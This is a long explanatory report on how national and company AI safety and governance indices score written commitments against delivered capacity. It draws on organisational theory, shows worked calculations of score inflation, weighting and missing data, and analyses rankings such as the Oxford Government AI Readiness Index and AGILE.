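# Promises and Delivered Capacity in AI Safety and Governance Scores

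## What do AI safety and governance scores claim to measure?

AI safety and governance scores rate how ready governments and companies are to manage artificial intelligence and its risks. Consultancies, universities, non-profits and international bodies publish them, mostly as rankings or grades. Chatham House, a London policy institute, observed in 2023 that rising in the rankings had become a matter of policy for many states. Many of the points are for documents such as national strategies, laws, signed pledges and company policies, which can exist without the staff, tests or enforcement that would make them work.

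Rwanda approved a National AI Policy in April 2023 and promised a Responsible AI Office to go with it. Three years later the office had not opened, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026). Chowdhury and Das put the cost of carrying out the policy at US$76.5 million over five years and the money raised by 2023 at US$1.2 million. Yet any index that gives a point for having a national AI strategy could have given Rwanda that point from April 2023.

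In June 2026, Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) described as the first Rwandan institution dedicated to AI. allAfrica reported that President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials in October to run the agency's operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. The agency's remit covers governance as well as adoption and investment, so it is still unclear how much of the promised oversight office's work it will do.

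An indicator is one measured item in an index, such as whether a country has a national AI strategy. A composite index combines many indicators into a single score, usually by averaging them. A declaration, signature, law or published policy is enough to satisfy a commitment indicator. A delivery indicator requires completed work, such as an inspection or a test of a model by outsiders. An index might list both whether the law allows inspections and how many took place last year under enforcement, but the first is a commitment indicator and the second is a delivery indicator.

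Delivered capacity is the working ability to do what a policy promises, as shown by staff, money, powers, tests, decisions or results. Score inflation is how far a score exceeds the one that delivered capacity alone would justify.

### Who publishes the scores

Some scores rate countries and some rate companies. A narrower group rates only frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify, test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models.

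The national indices include the Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, and the Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, grades companies in its AI Safety Index, and researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' risk management and the frameworks that describe it. The coverage figures for the national indices are for 2024 editions and come from *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, Puerta Pereira's survey of index methods for the Portulans Institute.

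| Family | Score and publisher | Who is rated | Question the publisher sets out to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National indices | Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights) | 188 countries | How ready are governments to use AI in delivering public services? |
| National indices | Global Index on Responsible AI (Global Center on AI Governance) | 138 countries and jurisdictions | How far have countries progressed towards responsible AI? |
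| Company scorecards | AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Leading AI developers; six in the first edition, in 2024 | How well do companies manage the risks of the AI they build? |
| Company scorecards | Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford and others) | Major model developers; ten in the first edition, in 2023 | How much do developers disclose about their models? |
| Ratings of safety frameworks | SaferAI's ratings | Major AI developers | How mature is a company's management of severe risks? |

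AI scores differ in what they claim to measure more than their titles suggest. Puerta Pereira sorts national indices into those about developing and adopting AI and those about governing it responsibly, with a few that do both. The adoption group includes Oxford Insights' readiness index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 countries and draws on data including internet access, science graduates and tariff rates. A country could do well on either index without having anyone able to examine a dangerous model. Chatham House made the related complaint that "readiness" and "capacity" are ambiguous concepts, which index makers gauge through different proxies.

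The same caution applies to companies. Disclosure and safety are different properties, and a developer may be frank about weak precautions.

### From promise to result

The path from a promise to a reduction in harm has five steps: a declaration, a binding rule, an institution with staff and money, an activity carried out, and an effect on harm. Commitment indicators measure the first two steps, and delivery indicators measure the last two. An institution can count as either commitment or delivery, depending on whether a scorer asks for its founding decree or its payroll.

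A declaration is the easiest step. Ghana launched a national AI strategy in April 2026, but its Responsible AI Authority was still a proposal when Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng discussed it that June in *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (allAfrica, 2026). The best-known declaration by companies is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers signed around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework.

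A binding rule adds a duty and usually a deadline. The European Union's AI Act gave every member state until 2 August 2025 to name at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, and one market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. Companies can also set their own rules. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels without matching safeguards. A company can rewrite its own policy but not a statute. California narrowed that difference in September 2025 with a law requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

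Rich governments also have trouble with staff and money. Chowdhury and Das count about 140 people in the EU's AI Office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before Brussels gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted that by October the European Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Austria had not named its authorities almost a year after the deadline, according to a Green party press release, APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026). The Greens had reason to dwell on the delay because they were criticising the government, but it is easy to check whether a country has named an authority.

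In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling very capable AI and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024. A scorer who had counted the new team as an institution would have had to withdraw the point within a year.

Appeals hearings for importers at the port of Tema in Ghana are an example of an activity carried out. The revenue authority began using software called Publican AI there in February 2026 to flag suspicious import declarations, and importers who dispute a valuation go to a secretariat in Accra. The secretariat sits twice a week, so by Boateng's account a trader flagged on Monday waits until Thursday. In April, however, freight forwarders went on strike over what they called the absence of any working appeals mechanism. Among companies, Anthropic gave the British and American government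 AI safety institutes access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, although no law required it to. The institutes published their test results the following month. The steps do not always come in order, and an organization may carry out an activity before it has a rule requiring it.

An effect on harm is the hardest step to observe. At Tema it would mean fewer traders paying charges based on a wrong valuation. Boateng instead reports customs revenue, which rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks, but revenue would rise whether the flags were right or merely hard to contest. Companies have a similar difficulty. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that filters it calls constitutional classifiers had cut the success rate of attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. That is about as close to this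 step as company evidence usually gets, and it still measures answers blocked in a test rather than injuries prevented.

### Why policy and practice part company

Sociologists studied the gap between formal policy and daily work long before anyone ranked AI policies. The standard starting point is *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). By formal structure, Meyer and Rowan mean the blueprint of an organisation's departments, positions and programmes, and the stated goals that link them. Earlier theories held that organisations adopt such structures because the structures coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations adopt them because courts, funders and public opinion expect them, and that adoption brings legitimacy and money whether or not the structures do anything. One of their examples is No Smoking signs, which firms need, "regardless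 of their enforcement", to avoid charges of negligence.

When the structure an organisation is expected to have conflicts with its work, strictly enforcing its own rules would put every inconsistency on record. Meyer and Rowan describe an alternative, decoupling, which is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. Managers keep the formal structure in place, let staff work out problems informally, and inspect as little as possible. Outside overseers often go along with this, and accrediting agencies and boards accept credentials without checking what is behind them. Decoupling need not be fraudulent, as staff who believe in the policy may work hard out of view to get good results.

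Meyer and Rowan's theory leads to three predictions about scores. Organisations in one industry should look alike on commitment indicators but vary widely in what they do, because they copy the same expected structures. Evidence for delivery indicators should be scarce, because the organisations with most to hide will avoid producing it. The gap between commitment and delivery should be widest where outsiders cannot judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast a car, which a customer can inspect, with a high-school graduate, who is harder to discredit. A safety department is closer to the school, because its product is an accident that does not happen. The paper offers illustrations and hypotheses but no measurements, so these predictions need to be tested against the scores.

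States can do the same thing on a larger scale. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) examined why decades of aid-funded reform had left many governments little better at basic tasks. They attribute this partly to "isomorphic mimicry", copying the outward forms of successful institutions elsewhere without their function. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission spent millions of dollars building a modern courthouse and jail. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique had rewritten its public finance laws, and a donor-designed assessment ranked its system above those of all other African countries except South Africa and Mauritius. On that assessment, Mozambique averaged a B on items about formal change and a C on items about implementation.

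Pritchett and colleagues chose these cases because they knew them well. None involves AI, but the mechanism carries over easily enough. Donors and international agencies reward a government for adopting "best practice" before anything works, which eases the pressure to make it work. Pritchett and colleagues call the result a capability trap. They add a second danger, "premature load bearing", in which a new institution is given tasks far beyond its capacity and fails at them. Chowdhury and Das describe a possible example in Bangladesh, whose AI policy of early 2026 proposes seven regulatory bodies. They expect a proposed data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from a ministry, most of them without a background in machine learning. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) returned to mimicry in a book chapter also called *Looking Like a State*.

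The theory predicts that scores on commitment indicators will rise quickly, above all where outside advisers supply the template, while capability does not change. In the bureaucratic quality ratings that Pritchett and colleagues used, which cover 1985 to 2009, the median country's rate of improvement was zero. If state capability generally changes this slowly, a readiness score that jumps in the year after a strategy appears probably reflects the strategy itself rather than a gain in capability.

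It may not be enough for scorers to count activities instead of policies. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does what its policy requires but the activity fails to serve its purpose. They consider the means–ends gap more prevalent and consequential. Growing demands for accountability push organisations to carry out their policies, even where nobody can tell whether the activity works. Organisations then become more complex internally, reform continually, and often divert resources from their core goal.

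Indian schools seem to show the gap between means and ends. After a 1996 survey found 48 percent of teachers absent in the rural areas it covered, the government expanded school budgets, hiring and training. Enrolment rose and buildings improved. Pritchett and colleagues report that when researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 percent. A delivery indicator that counted training courses would have shown steady progress. Similarly, an AI company could run every test in its framework before each release and still miss a dangerous ability because the tests don't detect it. Delivery indicators guard against the gap between policy and practice, but only evidence about outcomes can show whether the practice achieves its purpose.

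### When a low score misleads

Scores can also be too low, because capacity may exist that nobody has published. Meyer and Rowan also noted that an organisation that works efficiently but skips the expected ceremonies may be unable to document its efficiency. Index makers face this problem because they rely on the information they can find. According to Puerta Pereira, one limit of the Global Index on Responsible AI is that its country scores depend on the self-reported data available. A company may have good reasons not to publish, since a detailed account of how it guards its models would also help someone trying to steal them.

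A country can also build capacity before it writes formal rules. Moses Mugisha argued in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that Rwanda deliberately chose to build people's understanding of AI first, and gave roughly 70 per cent of its 2023 policy's substantive content to skills. On that view, the office is missing because Rwanda started with skills, and an index that looks for regulators would score the country too low. However, the 70 per cent is a share of the policy's text. Better evidence that the score is too low would be the number of officials who have finished training and what they can now do.

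## How does a written policy turn into points?

Building an index involves choosing indicators, gathering evidence, converting the results to a common scale, weighting them and combining them. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Each of these steps can favour written documents over actual work, usually for ordinary practical reasons.

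### Choosing indicators and gathering evidence

The OECD advises index makers to start from what they want to measure rather than from available indicators. This is hard in AI governance. A researcher can find a national AI strategy with a web search, and having one means roughly the same thing in Rwanda as in Austria. Finding out how many AI systems a regulator inspected last year may take a records request, and the figures may not be comparable because countries define inspections differently. For an index of more than a hundred countries, data on strategies is far easier to collect than data on inspections.

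The OECD notes that when comparable figures are scarce, index makers often use "soft" data from surveys and policy reviews, or proxies. One of its examples is using the number of employees who have access to a computer as a proxy for the number who use one. A strategy is a similar proxy for governing AI. The OECD recommends checking a proxy against other data, but in AI governance the data on delivery are usually missing. The OECD also objects to indices that add inputs to outputs. An index of innovation performance, for instance, should count new products and leave out research spending. By that rule, an index of how well countries govern AI should leave out strategies, which are at best an input.

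Some index makers try to collect both kinds of evidence. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 policy indicators, on topics such as impact assessments and public procurement, and for each one researchers look for government-led initiatives as well as policy frameworks. The index also takes points away from countries whose governments use AI systems that it classes as an unacceptable risk. This penalty depends on what a government does, regardless of what it has published. The search for initiatives adds less if coders accept the launch of a programme as proof that it works.

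### Putting everything on one scale

Indicators come in different units, so index makers convert them to a common scale, often 0 to 100. A popular method, min–max scaling, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and places the rest in proportion between them. On a yes-or-no indicator, one cabinet decision can therefore move a country from 0 to 100. Scores for delivery rarely change that quickly. If the leading country carries out 200 inspections a year and the lowest none, a country that doubles its inspections from 10 to 20 gains five points.

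Min–max scaling also stretches small differences, as the OECD points out. If coders' ratings of the quality of national strategies range from 80 to 90, rescaling spreads them from 0 to 100. Better drafting that raises a strategy's rating from 80 to 90 then earns as many points as going from no inspections to the most in the world.

### A formula for score inflation

Let P be a country's average score on commitment indicators, D its average score on delivery indicators, and w the share of the total weight that goes to commitments. The overall score is

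S = wP + (1 − w)D

Subtracting D gives the score inflation:

S − D = wP + (1 − w)D − D = w(P − D)

Inflation is therefore zero unless promises carry some weight and differ from delivery. It is negative for a body that does more than it declares. The formula is accurate only if D reflects the work done. If a regulator works well but publishes nothing, D is too low and the formula overstates the inflation.

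Most composite indices give every indicator the same weight, which the OECD says can disguise the lack of a statistical or empirical basis for choosing weights. Under equal weights, w is the share of indicators that a document can satisfy. An index maker who adds three more policy indicators because they are easy to collect raises w without deciding that policies matter more. The OECD also warns that weighting by data quality can favour whatever data is readily available, which has a similar effect.

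Suppose two invented countries are scored on four equally weighted indicators. Three cover documents (a strategy, a law and a signed pledge), so w is 0.75. The fourth covers delivery, measured as the share of planned inspections that the regulator carried out. Country A scores 100 on each document and 10 on inspections. Its overall score is 77.5, of which 67.5 points are inflation. Country B scores 50 on each document and 80 on inspections. Its overall score is 57.5, which is 22.5 points below its delivery score. Country B scores 20 points lower overall than Country A, even though it carries out eight times as large a share of its planned inspections.

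### What an average lets a country make up for

A leads because a high score on one indicator can offset a low score on another in an average, a property called compensability. In an extreme case given by the OECD, a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as a country that scores 6 on all four indicators. The OECD adds that the weights in an average are rates of exchange between indicators, although people usually read them as measures of importance. With the weights used to score A, ten extra points for a pledge cancel ten lost points for inspections.

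Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on the subject. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026), a paper on measuring countries' capacity to use AI, defends limits on compensation where strength in one essential dimension should not make up for weakness in another. Inspections look like such a case, because a third document does not make up for systems that nobody examined. Index makers can combine the same four numbers in several other ways. The last column of the table shows how B's result changes if someone wrongly records its delivery score as 20 instead of 80.

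| Rule for combining | Country A | Country B | Country B with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 77.5 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Geometric mean | 56.2 | 56.2 | 39.8 |
| Minimum | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Commitments × delivered share | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together. Both countries' scores multiply to ten million, so A still ties with B even though it skips nine inspections in ten. This rule does give a country more reason to fix its weakest point. By the OECD's calculation, the country with 21, 1, 1 and 1 gains 19% by raising one of its ones by a point, while the country with four sixes gains only 4% from a one-point increase. But a single zero reduces the whole score to zero.

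Taking the minimum puts B far ahead, but it uses only the weakest result. A could cut its commitments in two of its three documents until each scored 10, and its overall score would not change. Multiplying the average commitment score by the delivered share gives A 100 × 0.10 = 10 and B 50 × 0.80 = 40. This method counts a promise only to the extent that it was carried out. It also gives zero to a country with busy inspectors but no published policy, which would be unfair to any government that built capacity before it wrote rules.

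Both stricter rules are more sensitive to measurement error. The recording error lowers B's score by 15 points under the arithmetic mean and by 30 under either the minimum or multiplication. Since delivery is also the hardest thing to measure, a strict rule makes an index depend heavily on its least reliable data. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the average, but it doesn't show that A is better governed than B.

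### Stated weight and actual influence

An indicator's stated weight sets how many points it is worth. The indicator's influence on the ranking depends on how much countries' scores on it differ and whether those scores correlate with scores on the other indicators.

If every country has a strategy, the strategy indicator adds the same number of points to every score and cannot change anyone's rank. The variance of a yes-or-no indicator, which measures how much countries differ on it, is p(1 − p), where p is the share of countries that satisfy it. It peaks at 0.25 when half of them have a strategy and falls to about 0.05 when 95% do. AI strategies are still spreading, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than half of newly adopted ones came from developing countries new to AI policy. As the remaining countries adopt strategies, the indicator will affect the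 ranking less but continue to inflate scores. An index maker may then replace it with a finer question, such as whether the strategy has a timetable, which would separate countries again but still award points for a document.

Correlation works in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of four equally weighted indicators, three measure commitments and one measures delivery. If countries vary equally on each and all four are unrelated, the commitments account for 75% of the variance in the overall score, which matches their stated weight. If the three commitments always rise and fall together but stay unrelated to delivery, perhaps because governments tend to issue them as a package, they behave like one indicator with three times the weight. Variance grows with the square of the weight, so the commitments contribute nine times as much variance as delivery, or 90% of the total.

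The OECD calls this double counting but does not think a correlation alone proves it. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms online and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but someone still had to judge whether the two indicators measured the same thing.

Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, found such redundancy in the Global AI Index, Tortoise Media's ranking of 62 countries by AI capacity. Government strategy is one of its seven dimensions. They recalculated the ranking with the Choquet integral, a formula that can give less credit for high scores on two overlapping dimensions. It can also treat two dimensions as complements and give extra credit only up to the lower of the two scores. This would suit a rule and its enforcement, but Campello and colleagues set these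 relationships from correlations in the data, and a correlation cannot show that a rule is useless without inspectors.

### When nobody can find the evidence

A coder who finds no record of inspections has to decide how to score that gap. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents an index of how much people affected by AI can shape what its producers do. It defines three versions of each score. One counts missing evidence as zero, another leaves it out of the average, and the third counts it as full marks.

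The choice makes a large difference to the two invented countries. Suppose neither publishes its inspection figures.

| Treatment of the missing delivery score | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Figures published | 77.5 | 57.5 |
| Silence counts as zero | 75 | 37.5 |
| Silence left out | 100 | 50 |
| Silence counts as full marks | 100 | 62.5 |

Leaving the gap out gives A 22.5 extra points for hiding a poor record. Counting the gap as zero removes that gain, but it takes only 2.5 points from A and takes 20 from B, which did the work. A zero can mean that nobody inspected anything or that nobody published the results, and a reader can't tell which from the score.

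Estimating the missing value is no safer, because most statistical methods for filling gaps assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. The OECD gives income surveys as a counterexample, since rich households are less likely to answer, and notes that no statistical test can detect the problem. Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that delivery data has the same problem, because organisations with more to hide would publish less.

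Mushkani also reports coverage, the share of indicators for which coders found evidence. By definition, the gap between the lowest and highest versions of a score equals the share of indicators without evidence. In the pilot, with missing items left out, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 with coverage of about 40%, and Anthropic scored 0.20 with about 28%. The possible scores therefore span about 0.60 for OpenAI and 0.72 for Anthropic, several times the 0.12 difference between their scores. Those two had the best coverage of the group, so the pilot is weak evidence of which producer is ahead. For purchasing decisions, Mushkani recommends the version that counts missing evidence as zero, with minimum levels of coverage, but concedes that producers could game the index by publishing documents without putting them into practice.

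### Statistical audits

In a statistical audit, auditors recalculate an index many times under other reasonable choices and see how far the ranks move. The JRC does this at the request of index makers. For example, in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) ran 5,000 simulations of the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking of 139 economies. In each simulation, they drew new random weights for the index's seven main parts, picked an arithmetic or a geometric average, and either left gaps in the data or filled them by one of two methods.

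For 85 of the 139 economies, 90% of the simulated ranks fell within a range less than ten places wide. For seven, the range was more than twenty places wide. Brunei, officially 88th, had a range of 33 places, and Lagüera González and colleagues advise readers not to take such ranks at face value. Missing data once made the ranges much wider, and until 2016 more than 40 economies had ranges wider than twenty places. The index makers then began to require data for at least 66% of the indicators in each half of the index. None of the producers in Mushkani's pilot would meet that standard.

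The auditors also compared the indicators' weights with their actual influence. Two of the 78 indicators, foreign investment inflows and growth in labour productivity, each explained less than 9% of the variation in their group of indicators. A third, on the youth of the population, had a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index, so it added points mainly to economies that scored poorly on everything else. Lagüera González and colleagues observe that leaving a missing value out of an average is a "shadow" form of estimation, because the result is the same as filling the gap with the average of the other items. In an index that mixes commitments with delivery, this means estimating a country's missing inspection data from its policy documents.

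This kind of audit might miss score inflation. In the two-country example, A leads B whenever commitments carry more than seven-twelfths (about 58%) of the weight. Auditors who tried every commitment weight between 65% and 85% would find A ahead each time and could fairly call the result robust. But they would be testing only the arithmetic, not whether the documents measure governance at all. Lagüera González and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call statistical soundness "necessary but not sufficient".

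The JRC has carried out more than 100 audits, and in 2025 it published its fifth audit of the Network Readiness Index, which covers digital technology in general. There appears to be no JRC audit of an AI governance index. The nearest equivalent is the "statistical pre-audit" in Adeleke and colleagues' 2026 methodology for the Global Index on Responsible AI. It covers missing data, modelling choices and the sensitivity of the results to individual indicators. That is more checking than most AI rankings offer, but it may not be fully independent. Daniela Benavente co-wrote the methodology, and Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) thank her in *Global Index on Responsible AI* for a statistical review of the index. Campello and colleagues tested the Tortoise AI index from outside, but that index measures AI capacity more than governance. They examined only its weighting, its method of combining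 scores and its robustness, and took its choice of indicators as given.

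## What do national AI rankings reward?

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) ranked 195 countries in the latest Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a consultancy that also advises governments. Earlier editions assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the new one assesses how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. It has 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. Oxford Insights published the index in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 because some of the scores and ranks were wrong.

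### What earns points in the Oxford index

The report describes the six pillars but does not list the 69 indicators. The pillars' weights can be worked out from the corrected scores. The weights in the table below reproduce the printed overall scores for 14 countries to within 0.01 points. They do not fit the printed scores for Australia and New Zealand, but those scores are also inconsistent with the two countries' ranks.

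| Pillar | Implied weight | What earns points | Main kind of indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | A national vision for AI, resources for it, international cooperation | Commitment |
| Governance | 15% | Governance principles, public-sector practices and structures, conditions for regulatory compliance | Mostly commitment |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | Computing capacity, supporting technology, usable data | Delivery |
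| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | Trials and wider use of AI in government, online public services | Delivery |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | A mature AI sector, skilled people, use of AI by firms and researchers | Delivery |
| Resilience | 10% | Managing AI's social, economic and environmental effects, monitoring risks to safety and security | Mixed |

In Policy Capacity, a published strategy and a signed international agreement are commitments, while money spent on the strategy would be delivery. Iida and colleagues attribute Nigeria's strong result to investment in its AI sector, detailed policy documents and a "stated intention" to cooperate more with other countries, but only the investment is delivery. They also note that many countries still lack dedicated AI funding.

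In Governance, ethics principles and new laws are commitments, while a working regulator would be delivery. Iida and colleagues credit EU countries' strength on Policy Capacity, Governance and Resilience to the bloc's AI legislation, which they say is "gradually coming into force". Austria scored 87 on Governance although it had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities under the AI Act. Rwanda, whose Responsible AI Office had not opened, scored 78.75, ahead of Canada on 76.85. Neither country had its intended supervisory body in place, though either score could include credit for good public administration in general.

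Türkiye is a clearer case because the evidence comes from the index makers. Iida and colleagues write that Türkiye's strategy commitments from several years ago "remain unfulfilled", yet the country scored 77 on Policy Capacity, half a point behind France.

### Four perfect scores

Egypt, Serbia, Australia and the United Kingdom all scored 100 on Policy Capacity. Egypt ranked 51st overall in the December edition and 52nd after the correction.

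| | Egypt | Serbia | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rank | 52 | 40 | 9 | 3 |
| Policy Capacity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Governance | 67.5 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 92.3 |
| AI Infrastructure | 47.7 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 60.1 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Development and Diffusion | 47.7 | 35.8 | 62.7 | 68.5 |
| Resilience | 61.1 | 44.4 | 82.9 | 83.3 |

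The four governments may well have everything the pillar checks for. Egypt, for example, published the second edition of its national strategy in early 2025. But Iida and colleagues define Policy Capacity as the ability to "design and implement effective AI policies". By that definition, Egypt would be as good at implementing AI policy as the United Kingdom and much better than Japan, which scored 70. More likely, the indicators record only whether certain policies and arrangements exist, so a government reaches the maximum score before anyone has compared results.

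The scores also bunch together. Five countries, including Chile, China and the United States, scored exactly 92.5, and another five scored exactly 92. Ties are rare in the AI Infrastructure scores. A few questions with only two or three possible answers would produce this pattern.

Policy points are also easier to gain than infrastructure points. Morocco ranks 86th, with 23 on Policy Capacity. If it scored 100 there and changed nothing else, it would gain 7.7 points overall and climb to about 71st. To gain as much from AI Infrastructure, it would have to raise that score from 48 to 79, a level only the United States exceeds.

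Even so, the whole index is less inflated than its first pillar. Without Policy Capacity, Egypt would fall only about eight places. A rough estimate of score inflation treats Policy Capacity and Governance entirely as commitments and the other four pillars entirely as delivery. This gives 7.1 points for Egypt, 8.7 for Serbia, 3.9 for Australia and 5.9 for the United Kingdom. These amounts are modest because the other four pillars carry three-quarters of the weight. However, most of that weight goes to the ability to build and use AI, not to supervise it.

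The Public Sector Adoption pillar does reward work beyond writing a strategy. The United Kingdom had a perfect policy score but scored 68.9 on this pillar, well behind Bangladesh on 82.8. The pillar relies partly on online government services, which are only a proxy for AI use. It also depends on what researchers can see from outside. China scored 49, but Iida and colleagues acknowledge limited access to data on what its government has deployed, and they believe its overall rank of 8th understates its position.

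Resilience is harder to classify as commitment or delivered capacity. Kenya ranks 18th for resilience, ahead of the Netherlands and Sweden. It is also the only country in Sub-Saharan Africa that belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. Iida and colleagues attribute the Pacific region's relatively good result to Australia and New Zealand, which have joined the network and set up their own institutes. Joining the network is a commitment, while an institute counts as delivered capacity once it has staff and tests models.

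### AGILE, the IMF and the Center for AI and Digital Policy

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators. Four of these indicators cover a country's AI strategy. Each gives 100 points, the first for having released a strategy and the others if the strategy contains targets or specific plans, mentions training, or addresses ethics. A single document can therefore earn full marks on all four, even if nobody carries out its plans. All 40 countries have a strategy, so the first indicator no longer separates them.

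Most of the other indicators in AGILE's pillar on governance instruments work the same way. Zeng and colleagues ask whether a country has established or designated a governance body, issued principles, introduced a way of assessing AI's impact and joined international agreements. Their indicator for a comprehensive AI law also covers laws that a country is still drafting. The United States fell from first place in the ranking to second, behind China. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a more lenient approach to legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The index comes mostly from research institutes in Beijing, with Chinese government funding.

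AGILE also has a pillar called governance effectiveness. Its data include school mathematics scores, surveys of public trust in AI, women's share of AI researchers, internet use among older people, popular open models and research papers on governance. A government could not raise many of these by decree, but none of them records an inspection, a fine or a system withdrawn from use. Middle-income countries averaged 46 on the pillar and high-income countries 43, a gap that Zeng and colleagues link to greater public acceptance of AI in the middle-income group. Public trust is weak evidence of effective governance if people trust systems that nobody has checked.

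Publishing policy documents does less to raise a country's score on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which proposes ranking countries on a different kind of preparedness, describes the IMF index as measuring economic preparedness across digital infrastructure, human capital and regulation. An AI strategy does not improve internet access or the supply of science graduates just by being published. However, the IMF index is also of little use for judging AI policy.

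The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US non-profit, rates 80 countries on how well their AI policies and practices fit democratic values. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom lead its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). CAIDP uses 12 metrics, which it has revised to examine how countries implement UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The report has almost 1,500 pages and more than 7,000 footnotes, so its country reports can describe practices that a yes-or-no indicator would miss. CAIDP also campaigns for some of the instruments it tracks, including the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and may therefore be inclined to treat a signature as progress.

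### How much of this is about safety?

Readiness to adopt AI is different from readiness to control it. The Oxford index puts explicit monitoring of safety and security risks under Resilience, which has a tenth of the weight and also covers jobs and the environment. The IMF index is about the economy. CAIDP's ratings concern rights and democratic oversight, which overlap with safety where they involve human control of AI systems. AGILE has indicators for AI incidents and safety research, but these are among dozens of others.

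*Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a separate ranking from the AGILE team, covers the same number of countries and is much closer to this report's subject. It has six pillars, including national safety institutions, safety laws and frameworks, research, and planning for existential risks. The United States leads with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Argentina, in 13th place, scores 27.9.

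Even here, many points depend on declarations and founding dates. The team measures international participation by counting ten statements, commitments and meetings from 2023 and 2024, including the Bletchley Declaration. Nine countries and the European Union get credit for a safety institution. Argentina, one of the nine, gets it for an Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The source is a government notice about new tools against cybercrime, and a police unit that uses AI against criminals may not be able to examine a dangerous model.

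The pillar on existential risk is stricter. The team found no government plan for such risks in any of the 40 countries, so no government received credit for one. The remaining 40% of the pillar's score comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for AI companies' existential safety strategies, the best of which was Anthropic's D+. A ranking can therefore expose a failure shared by every country if it uses a demanding indicator.

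Denmark has the highest Resilience score of the 195 countries in the Oxford index, at 90.0, but ranks 37th of 40 in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. The safety ranking is ten months older. Denmark had neither a national AI safety institute nor any of the ten forms of participation that the AGILE team counted.

### Do the rankings agree?

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared five indices: the Oxford, IMF and Tortoise indices; Stanford's AI Vibrancy Tool, which tracks research and notable models; and the OECD's Going Digital data, which cover digital technology in general. Their average correlation was 0.47. At that level, one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in another. Adding AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which also looks for evidence of implementation, lowered the average to 0.33.

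| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 |
| Oxford and AGILE | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

A country's position can differ widely from one ranking to another. The gap between India's best and worst ranks was 61 places, compared with 31 for China, 30 for Estonia and four for the United States.

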